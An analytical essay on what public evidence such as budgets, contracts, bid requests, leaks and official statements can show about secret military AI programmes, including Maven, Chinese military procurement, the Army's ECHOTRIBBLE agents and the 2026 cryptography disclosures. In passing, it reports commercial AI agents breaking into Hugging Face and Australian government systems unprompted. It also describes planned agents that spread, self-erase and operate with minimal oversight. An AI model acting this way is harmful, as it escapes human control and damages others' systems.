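# What Public Evidence Can Establish About Classified AI Capability

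## How outsiders piece together a secret AI programme

Governments keep part of their work on artificial intelligence secret, mostly the part that serves armed forces and intelligence agencies. Journalists, academics and think-tank analysts try to work out what these programmes can do all the same. They read budgets and contracts, buy satellite images, follow lawsuits and talk to people who have left government. What they produce is a reconstruction: an account of a secret programme inferred from open sources, meaning information that anyone can lawfully obtain. (Programmers use "open source" for software with published code, which is a different matter.)

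*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is a good recent example of such a reconstruction. Maven Smart System is software from the data company Palantir that puts sensor data on one map, marks possible targets, and lets US officers pick a weapon and order the strike. Much of what it does is secret. The paper draws on demonstration videos, budget documents, press reports on the 2026 war in Iran and a book of interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson. Like most reconstructions, it also uses sources that readers can't look up, in this case unpublished Palantir papers and remarks from industry sources.

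### What "classified" and "open" mean

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an authorised US official to classify information that the government owns or controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into a listed category. The official must be able to describe the damage. "Confidential" covers damage, "Secret" serious damage, and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage. One listed category is the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". Here, a capability is what a system can do in practice, and it is classified when the state restricts by law who may know about it. A system's existence can therefore be public while its capability stays secret.

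Under the order, a leak does not declassify information. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone, which comes close to an official admission that outsiders can piece together secrets from unclassified material.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, defines open-source intelligence in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* as intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information, including paid data. Leaks are harder to categorise. Reese (2024), in *Open-Source Intelligence and the Challenges of Overclassification*, notes that American analysts could not treat the US documents on WikiLeaks as open because the government still classified them, though they could have argued for using another government's documents found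 the same way. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, add that a strict test of legality would, in some countries, exclude stolen data that investigators routinely use. An ordinary reader can treat a newspaper's account of a leak as an open source, whatever the status of the document behind it.

Joseph Hatfield, who teaches at the US Naval Academy, rejects open-source intelligence as a category. He argued on *Is it time to redefine OSINT?*, a podcast from the defence-information company Janes, that other branches of intelligence are named after the kind of source, such as a human being, an image or a signal. Open-source intelligence is named after who has access to the source, which may be a person's statement or a photograph. That leaves it defined only as "not classified", and Hatfield compares it to the household junk drawer where people put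 whatever fits nowhere else. Availability is also hard to define, because a physics paper is public but a reader who knows no physics can do nothing with it.

Hatfield accepts that public information is useful. Sean Corbett, the podcast's co-host, partly agreed with the argument but said analysts still need a name for material that agencies would otherwise leave out. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi prefer to define the field by its practice of collecting, checking and exploiting public information to meet a need. They also note how much such work can achieve. Bellingcat, a group of civilian investigators, used it to identify the Russian military intelligence officers involved in poisoning Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury.

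Hatfield's logic seems right, and the negative definition of open sources is the useful part for secret programmes. The open sources on such a programme are whatever officials have not withheld, so their contents depend on those officials' decisions about secrecy.

### The material and its users

Outsiders start with official documents such as budgets, executive orders and testimony to legislatures. Procurement records show what an agency asked companies to supply. Scientific papers show what its researchers can do, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, collects and analyses them systematically. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that this practice would also work for AI, though it might catch only projects that are not hidden. For covert projects, it points to informants and intercepted signals.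 Satellite images show buildings, and trade and production data show where chips went. Court papers can contain statements that neither side would have volunteered. In one current case, Anthropic, whose language model Claude runs inside Maven, is fighting the Pentagon over being designated a "supply chain risk".

Leaks and anonymous interviews are the hardest of these sources to check, but often the most informative. The Pentagon's decision to make Maven a permanent budget programme first became public through a letter seen by Reuters, as reported in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In Manson's book, an unnamed official credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but outsiders cannot test either number.

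States were the first to gather open-source intelligence in an organised way, and they still do most of it. *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024), a CIA officer's account, dates the US effort to February 1941, when the government set up a service to monitor foreign broadcasts. Newsrooms, universities, commercial firms and groups like Bellingcat now work with much of the same material.

### From intention to effect

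A government AI programme can be divided into seven stages: intention, money, contract, working system, fielded system, performance in use, and effect on the world. Outsiders usually see the early stages far better than the late ones. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a related problem, detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control. It rated procurement and budget records as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value, and noted that many of the most telling traces are in companies' private logs.

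Maven has left public evidence at every link, and at every link the evidence stops short of the next.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested, so a published aim and a famous supplier were not yet enough to show that a system existed. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a second platform, the Joint Fires Network. The request is a proposal to Congress and does not give separate figures for the two. Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. The government can spend far less than a contract's ceiling.

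Demonstration videos often do not settle whether a working system exists. In 2023 Palantir published a video in which an analyst questions an AI assistant about a battlefield and then carries out parts of a plan from the same screen. CSIS points out that the scenario illustrated features still to come.

By 2026 the military had clearly fielded Maven. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon official James Mazol as saying Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. These figures don't measure how well the software serves its users.

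The two findings on performance point in different directions. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports, citing Bloomberg, that in tests from around the same period Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns staff and speed and the second concerns object recognition. Both are old, and the software has changed a good deal since.

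Outsiders can also look at a programme's reported effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. CSIS reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. But 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's figure, so the pace must have depended on more than the software, presumably on how many targets planners had prepared in advance. A count of strikes also doesn't show how many hit the right target or whether they changed the course of the war.

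### Five questions that people run together

Asking what a secret AI programme can do usually means asking five questions at once: whether it exists, how large it is, what it is for, how well it works and how people use it. Evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

Public evidence commonly shows that a secret AI programme exists but not how good it is. In June 2026 a US executive order told agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of AI models (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order is public, but the scores will be secret. Evidence can also show what a programme is for while leaving its existence in doubt. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) examines thousands of public bid requests from China's armed forces, which show what officers wanted to buy. Other evidence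 can limit a programme's possible size without showing its purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses chip production and ownership figures to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden computer cluster, whatever its owner might run on it.

Public figures for Maven's size conflict, although size looks like the easiest of the five to establish because it is reported in numbers. CSIS takes a reported 20,000 users in May 2025, applies Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months, and estimates about 80,000 a year later. The same growth rate gives 50,000 for January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure. But it also implies 10,000 or fewer for most of 2024, when Palantir's chief technology officer told a congressional committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. Either one of these statements is loose, or "user" has meant different things.

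Outsiders struggle most to establish how well a secret system works, because they cannot try it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates systems that stay inside an organisation as harder to monitor than released ones, and lists cyber espionage, spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and official interviews as remedies. Of these, an outside analyst can hope for little beyond a leak or a whistleblower.

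### Odds and ranges

Because the evidence is always partial, outsiders state their conclusions as probabilities. Jack Zlotnick made this point for the CIA's analysts in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. They also work from incomplete evidence and hedge with words such as "very likely" and "possibly". Three terms make the hedging more exact. The figures that follow are invented.

The prior probability of a claim is how likely it was before the latest evidence came in. Suppose 20 countries have similar armies and budgets, and 4 of them openly run an AI targeting programme. A reasonable prior probability that another similar country runs one is 20 per cent. That figure is probably too low, since it leaves out any secret programmes among the 20.

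The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the country's army advertises for people to label aerial photographs. If 60 per cent of armies with a targeting programme place such advertisements, and 15 per cent of armies without one do so for mapping or flood relief, the ratio is 60 to 15, or 4. To apply it, turn the prior into odds: 20 per cent is 1 to 4. Multiply by the ratio and the odds become 4 to 4, which is 50 per cent. *Theorem for Prediction*, another paper from the CIA's collection, sets out the same rule with P for the prior odds, L for the likelihood ratio and R for the revised odds:

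R = P × L

A fairly suggestive advertisement therefore raises the claim only from unlikely to even odds. Evidence that is about as likely to appear whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds. Much of the evidence that analysts call "consistent with" a claim is of this kind. For example, CSIS raises the possibility that the Pentagon uses AI agents to write Maven's own code, and finds Palantir's description of one of its tools consistent with that, "though not definitive proof". Palantir would presumably sell the tool in either case.

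An interval is a range that should contain the true value, with a statement of how often such ranges do. For example, a satellite image might show a military data centre with electrical equipment for 20 megawatts. If each chip, including its cooling, draws between 1.25 and 2 kilowatts, the site can power between 10,000 and 16,000 chips. An analyst who calls this a 90 per cent interval is claiming that nine in ten ranges made with the same care would include the true number. The range covers how many chips the site could power, and the site may have fewer if its halls are partly empty.

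### Where reconstructions go wrong

Some facts are missing. A programme may leave few traces that outsiders can observe, such as a building or a purchase, or nobody may have looked in the right place. More searching helps, up to a point.

More searching does not correct selection bias, the error that arises when the facts that surface differ systematically from those that stay hidden. Mazol and Stanley help run the Pentagon's AI effort, and Palantir sells Maven, so all of them have reason to talk about Maven's successes. Mazol gave the user figures first at a conference where he also argued for a programme of secure data centres, and then before Congress. More statements from the same sources would not make the record any less one-sided.

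Finally, analysts with sound facts can still claim more than those facts support. CSIS is careful in many places about what it could not confirm, but it also asserts that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives considerable evidence for the speed but no error rate to support the claim about rigor and judgment.

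## What inventories, contracts and requests for bids leave out

Most attempts to study a secret AI programme start with the paperwork governments produce when they buy things. Agencies keep inventories of the AI they already use. They also publish contract records and award notices, which show who won the work and sometimes for how much, and requests for proposals (RFPs), which invite companies to bid.

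Inventories, contracts and requests for bids all have gaps, and whether more searching would fill a gap depends on its cause. A rule may exempt an agency from publishing at all. An agency may announce a purchase without itemising what it bought. Officials may take a document offline after researchers have copied it, or write one so vaguely that nobody can tell what it was for.

### Exempt by rule

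President Trump's Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, but only the non-classified and non-sensitive ones. An agency could therefore leave out a sensitive use even if it was unclassified. Congress has since required inventories from certain agencies, and most of the executive branch must now publish one, but the Department of Defense doesn't have to.

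Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, had to get around that exemption for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). They searched agencies' public inventories and the news to choose nine civilian AI purchases for close study, but agency leaders had to point out one of them, a recent system, because it wasn't in the inventory. The auditors had no Pentagon inventory to search, so they went through a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities with officials and chose four: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for a new Army combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, which sets up shared AI infrastructure for the Army.

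The figure of 200 is valuable because outsiders rarely get a total to measure against. Four out of 200 is a coverage of at most 2 per cent, where coverage means the share of a known total that a public dataset includes. Analysts know of many more Pentagon projects from budgets and the press, so the coverage of the whole public record must be higher, but nobody can calculate it without seeing the list. Some of the "activities" may be studies rather than working systems, and several may belong to one programme.

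### Purchases that nobody itemises

Federal buyers normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts. GAO found that they had used agreements outside that rulebook for some of the more advanced AI. The main kind is the "other transaction agreement", which Congress created so that agencies could work with companies that avoid government contracting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

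GAO had warned earlier that these agreements could provide less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. They don't always include the standard clauses that let officials see a contractor's costs, so the government may never receive some of the missing information either.

The four companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) revealed more about the military's dealings with them, based on records that the news site The Intercept had sued to obtain. The lawsuit filled a gap in the public evidence, but the news came 14 months after the awards.

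Agencies also acquire AI as part of other purchases. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency had not requested. A search of contract notices for "artificial intelligence" would probably miss this purchase. A military logistics package could include an AI feature in the same way.

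Sometimes a requirement is missing because no one wrote it down. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new tools quickly. The agency later found that it couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and it is adding performance measures before it awards follow-on contracts. Reading every early Maven contract would not have revealed what the system was supposed to do or how well it did it.

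The number of contracts is also a poor measure of the number of systems. GAO's 13 cases involved 44 contracts and agreements, more than three each. Agencies have since retired three of the 13. One of these, a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, never went into production. GAO chose its cases for variety, so the three retirements are weak evidence of how often federal AI projects fail, but the veterans' tool shows that a contract can end without a system going into production.

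### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that commercial AI would go onto its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It also lists the network tiers, Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data, and gives the terms of use as "lawful operational use".

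According to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2026), the morning's press release listed seven firms, and the office of the Pentagon's technology chief added Oracle later that day in a post on X. An analyst who works from the first news stories will therefore count one firm fewer than the final release lists.

*Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the department did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms. Officials said the purpose was to streamline data synthesis, improve situational understanding and help with decisions, which would describe a document search tool and a targeting aid equally well. The list of companies includes both firms that build language models and firms that mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so it doesn't show how many different models the military would run, or which ones.

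"Lawful operational use" sets no limit beyond the law. That was probably deliberate, since Anthropic had just fallen out with the Pentagon by refusing to allow unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic is missing from the list, although its models were on the classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, more than four months after the announcement, that the Pentagon was still completing the switch. The May release recorded new deals, so readers who treated it as an inventory of what was running would have missed a major supplier.

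Vincent also reports that officials described early use of frontier models tuned for the military. A tuned model can behave differently from the public version, so tests of the public version are only a rough guide to the classified one.

### What the Chinese armed forces publish

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) does not publish an inventory of its AI either, but it advertises for suppliers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has based three studies on those advertisements and the resulting awards. The earliest used 343 award notices from 2020.

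In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and with language models that sorted notices by topic, and they checked a subset by hand. In all, 3,789 organisations had bid and 1,560 had won at least one award. The increase from the earlier study's 343 notices does not measure how fast Chinese military AI has grown, because the two studies cover different lengths of time and used different search methods.

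"AI-related" is a wide category here. It takes in language models and autonomous vehicles, but also virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing.

Only 2,090 of the notices give a contract value, and those add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. If the other 767 were worth the same on average, the total would be about $732 million, but officials may leave out the value precisely when a contract is large or sensitive. Either total is less than the $800 million in combined ceilings on the Pentagon's four agreements of July 2025, though the Pentagon may spend less than those ceilings. Even so, the comparison suggests that either the PLA spends remarkably little on AI or most of its money goes through contracts that it doesn't advertise. McFaul and colleagues take the second view. They say their data almost certainly understate the full scope, and that a company that does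 well on a public contract can go on to win invitation-only or sole-source work.

That remark complicates one of the study's main findings. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that don't report state ownership. The study concludes that such firms appear to play a substantial role in supplying the PLA with AI. But if the PLA publishes notices partly to reach companies that have never worked with it, while its established suppliers can get work without a public notice, newcomers will be more common in the public data than in PLA buying as a whole. The firms' share of public awards is solid evidence that newcomers win military work, but weak evidence of how large a role they play.

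The study's finding on growth has a similar problem. The number of notices published between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (the study gives 16, apparently by dividing by the later figure). The authors left out January to April because they were missing a batch of contracts from early 2023, and for that reason they declined to draw definitive conclusions from the monthly figures. On the next page they nonetheless state that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement. The number of published notices may have risen because the PLA bought more, or because it published more of what it bought.

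### Taken offline, or too vague to count

For CSET's third study, Probasco and colleagues examined requests for proposals (RFPs) instead of contract awards. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024 and had a language model translate them and extract the details. They also read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese for the ones they used. None of the RFPs was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments.

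The PLA is certainly buying major weapons, but through channels that these RFPs don't cover. The absence of major weapons from the dataset is therefore very little evidence about the PLA. An analyst can't use these RFPs to argue that Chinese military AI is all small experiments, because the large projects would not have appeared in them.

The RFPs are no longer online. The PLA may have been clearing out expired notices, or it may have removed them because it noticed who was reading them. Because the documents are offline and sensitive, the CSET study quotes them without citing them, although it invites readers to write in about sources. Most readers therefore can't check a quotation against its original, read the surrounding requirements, or find out which unit issued the request. They depend on CSET's selection and translation. CSET's work looks careful, but nobody else can easily repeat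 it.

Other RFPs survive in CSET's files but are of limited use. Some don't contain enough detail to show which AI technique or military task they concern, and others cover several at once. CSET therefore pointed out areas where it had noticed a concentration of effort instead of counting RFPs by type. One of its main findings, that the PLA puts particular emphasis on detecting American ships and submarines, is based on the judgment of experienced people who read a great many documents rather than on a percentage.

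The totals of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards are not enough to show that fewer than a third of the requests led to a contract, because part of early 2023 is missing from the awards and the PLA may not announce every winner.

### One request, followed from intention to effect

One of the RFPs was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets, presumably mostly drones, at once over distances of more than 200 miles. This request is among the most concrete in this material, so it is a fair test of how far an analyst can trace the chain from intention to effect using an RFP.

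The intention is plain. Some part of the PLA wanted this, and gave figures against which it could judge a bid.

An outsider can only guess how much this contract was worth. If it resembled the average award with a published value, it was worth around $256,000, which might pay a small team to write control software or build a simulation but wouldn't buy 80 military drones.

An analyst would need the matching award notice to establish that there was a contract. Finding that notice requires knowing who issued the request and when, but those details disappeared from view with the original.

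Nothing public shows whether a working system followed. The number of aircraft doesn't make one implausible, since light-show companies fly thousands of drones from one computer. But they fly them over a single site with nobody jamming the signal, and the 200 miles is probably the harder part. There is no public evidence about fielding, performance or effect. The RFP documents the first of the seven stages and hints at the second.

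A request for bids is mostly evidence of what the buyer did not have when the notice went out. Armies do reorder things they already own, and one unit may ask for what another has had for years. Still, a unit that asks industry to develop a system is less likely to have it already. The request raises the odds that the PLA will have the capability later and lowers the odds that this unit had it in 2023 or 2024. Commentary on such requests tends to overlook the evidence that the unit lacked the capability.

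How much an RFP raises the odds of a fielded system depends on how many requests survive each step. Suppose that 70 per cent lead to a contract, 50 per cent of those contracts produce something that works, and a third of the working systems reach units in the field. Then about 12 in 100 requests end in a fielded system. With more generous rates of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, about 50 in 100 do. I invented these rates, and outsiders have no good data for choosing between them. An RFP alone therefore can't show whether a fielded system is unlikely or about as likely as not.

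Requests can fail for ordinary reasons, such as price. Army officials told GAO about AI software that would improve targeting on the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle. One proposal priced the licence at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army rejected it and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. An outsider who had seen only the requirement and the bid might have wrongly reported that the Army had an AI targeting programme costing half a billion dollars a year.

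### ECHOTRIBBLE

A second test comes from the United States, where outsiders can still read much of the original request. ECHOTRIBBLE is the US Army's code name for a plan to build AI agents that would hunt down targets in computer networks. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. Biddle (2026) first reported the plan in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, published in The Intercept on 19 October, using documents the Army had sent to possible contractors.

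*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how much about the project was already public, a good deal of it on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center. The Center, a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, runs the project with Army Cyber Command's technology centre. On 24 June it held an event for 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services. In an example from its slides, the program is loaded on one laptop, looks for nearby machines and spreads to three of them, a Windows 11 PC, an iPad and a desktop Mac, with a version built for each. In July, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), a notice appeared on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies gave presentations, and the assessors picked one on 8 October. The Center has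 not named the company.

Anyone who had known where to look could have found the project before the leak. Its official title, "Agentic C2 Framework Tool" (C2 is short for command and control), does not suggest an attack weapon.

Biddle reported that in a leaked question-and-answer document for vendors, the Army said ECHOTRIBBLE was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Help Net Security adds that the agents were supposed to erase themselves when finished and report back as little as possible. The public papers already mentioned "neutralizing" threats or targets, which a reader could take as describing defence. They gave technical details as specific as the version of Windows but left out the offensive focus, the main thing a foreign government would want to know.

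Help Net Security says it is not known whether the tool exists, and Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions. The only delivery date in the public record is misleading. The June slides put delivery of a prototype at around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, which would mean work began in late May, before the June event. But the assessors did not choose a bid until October, and a statement of work and a contract were still to come. If the work takes six months, the prototype will arrive in April 2027 at the earliest, at least four months later than the slides indicate.

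On 12 October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told a conference that his AI agents work on both defending and attacking networks, and that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). According to the innovation centre's page, the ECHOTRIBBLE tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Both statements can be accurate, because Eubank was describing current practice and the page describes a tool the Army wants. His statement is only mild evidence that no such tool is in use, because a general speaking in public would probably say the same thing either way.

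The best evidence that the Army could get a working tool comes from incidents outside its paperwork. In the months before the leak, commercial AI agents that nobody had told to attack anything broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into Australian government computers, so the basic ability exists. What the Army asked for is harder, because its agents would have to reach the right target, leave other systems alone and then disappear. Nothing public shows that anyone has managed this reliably.

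### How far to trust paperwork written for vendors

Analysts value procurement records because officers who describe their needs badly get useless bids, which gives them an incentive to be accurate. Officers are also writing for domestic companies rather than foreign governments, which removes one motive to boast. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA's requests strikingly explicit about sensitive work in space, cyber operations and psychological warfare. They think this is probably because the PLA wanted commercial firms with no defence background, which would need the details spelled out.

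The argument is fairly convincing about what a military wants. The PLA requested software that recognises people by the way they walk, which is hard to explain unless somebody wanted it. Officers could plant a false request to mislead foreign analysts, but they would then have to deal with bids from real companies.

It holds up less well on other points. Vendors don't need to know what a system is ultimately for, and ECHOTRIBBLE's public notices left that out and still drew 65 replies. Buyers also can't assume that foreigners won't read their notices. CSET has been publishing studies of PLA procurement for several years, and the PLA has presumably noticed. If it now writes its notices with foreign readers in mind, the older ones are better evidence than the newer ones.

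The people who write a requirement also have an incentive to be accurate only about what they want. An officer who asks for control of 80 aircraft doesn't need to know whether that is possible, and may ask for more than he expects to get.

A request to repair a system, train its operators or connect it to other equipment is much stronger evidence that the system exists than a request to develop it, because armies rarely pay to support a system they don't have. Probasco and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of PLA notices partly to catch early signs of operational use, which would probably appear in requests like these. Such requests would still provide little evidence of how well a system works. Agencies have trouble measuring that even for AI they have bought, and officials at all five agencies in GAO's study said they struggled to decide how to test it.

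## Abilities that leave no physical trace

A trace is observable evidence that a programme leaves by doing its work, such as a contract notice, a new building or a job advertisement. An army that needs a data centre, for example, has to house it in a building. A press release or a leak is different, because somebody has to decide to disclose the information.

The table ranks what goes into an AI programme and what comes out of it, roughly from the most visible to the least.

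| Input or output | What outsiders can observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Satellite images, grid connections, planning files | Which programme uses the halls |
| Chips | Production, sales, export licences | Smuggled or rented chips, and the work they do |
| Staff | Job advertisements, career histories | What the staff have found |
| Money | Budget lines, contracts | Secret budgets, and AI bought inside larger purchases |
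| Training data | Purchases from data vendors, hiring of labellers | Data the state already holds |
| Algorithms | Papers and patents | Improvements that nobody publishes |
| Model weights | Almost nothing, unless someone releases or steals them | How many versions exist, and what each can do |
| Skill in using a model | Almost nothing | Prompts, connected tools, working habits |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold everything the model has learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

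Whether chips or buildings are more useful to track depends on who is looking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* ranks chips above buildings because few companies make advanced chips, covert data centres may be hard to detect, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. But that ranking is meant for treaty inspectors, who could monitor factories. A journalist with satellite pictures and no right of entry will often learn more from buildings.

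### Programmes that look the same from outside

Here, an algorithm is the procedure for training or running a model. Suppose two agencies each own 10,000 identical chips, and one has a training algorithm that needs a third of the computing for the same result. That agency can train a model that its rival would need 30,000 chips to train, yet their buildings and electricity bills are the same. Counting chips and power can still set an upper limit on estimates of what either agency could do, but it can't show which has the better algorithm.

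Even someone standing next to the machines might not be able to tell what they are computing. According to *Mechanisms*, inspectors would probably find it difficult to work this out from outward measures such as a data centre's power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it.

Adapting an existing model is even harder to detect because it takes so little computing. In a rough calculation with invented but plausible figures, a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments), using 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. An intelligence agency then trains a copy further on 30 billion tokens of its own reports, about 75 million pages. This is a thousandth as much text, so one pass takes about 9,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for nine days. If the agency needs ten times as much computing to get good results, 1,000 chips can do it in three months, which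 a large data centre could fit in between other jobs.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported Pentagon plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, commercial language models could until then read secret documents to answer questions but did not learn from them. Training would change the weights, making information from surveillance reports or battlefield assessments part of the model.

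The work would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with a security clearance. Officials planned to try the method on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite imagery.

Little of this would leave a trace. The Pentagon already has data centres that run commercial models on classified networks, so it might not need a new one. If company staff rarely see the data, the companies don't need to advertise for many people with clearances. The unclassified trial is the part most likely to become public, through a contract or a conference talk. A purchase of satellite imagery would prove nothing, because the Pentagon buys it anyway.

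The September reports of frontier models tuned for the military are consistent with the plan but don't confirm it, since a company can tune a model for military use on unclassified text. From outside, a model trained on ten years of intelligence reports looks like the commercial one and may well have the same name.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They also say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They haven't named the algorithms,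 and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

As far as anyone can tell, the work needed no new building or purchase. The public learned of it because people talked and governments decided to issue a warning.

People had been guessing for more than a week. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has worked at OpenAI, posted that the labs were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells", according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Aaronson predicted that some future results would break systems in use, and readers took this to mean that something had already been broken. On 29 November an outsider who said he had been given a briefing posted the scrambled title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper, and others had unscrambled it by the next morning. But the paper was not the secret that mattered. It was a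 theoretical result on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, with no practical consequences.

On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, as quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a joint statement with two other US agencies. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

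**The discovery's existence** is about as well established as a secret can be. Both companies and three US agencies have said it exists. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, so the British confirmation may not be independent.

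**Which algorithms it affects** has to be inferred. The best public attempt is *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), which examines guidance the NSA issued on the same day. The guidance tells operators to look for several kinds of cryptography that are not on the agency's approved lists, including elliptic curves other than two large ones. Elliptic curves and an older system called RSA underlie most web encryption, but RSA is not among the suspected algorithms. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves, including one called P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would pose no threat without progress in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentions none.

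One problem with this reasoning is that the older of the two approved lists, from 2015, already left out P-256, so the NSA might have issued much the same guidance whatever the companies had found. Other hints are mixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects these statements and warns that some may not rest on inside knowledge.

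Reuters then reported, in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), that Chrome will show a full-page warning from mid-March on sites whose certificates rely on P-256. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, so this is a disruptive step to take on a hunch. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also dropping the curve but said it had no inside information, so its decision shows only that it found the public evidence convincing. Google's decision is stronger evidence because Google is reportedly one of the companies that briefed the government. The weakness is probably in the 256-bit curves, though no official has confirmed this.

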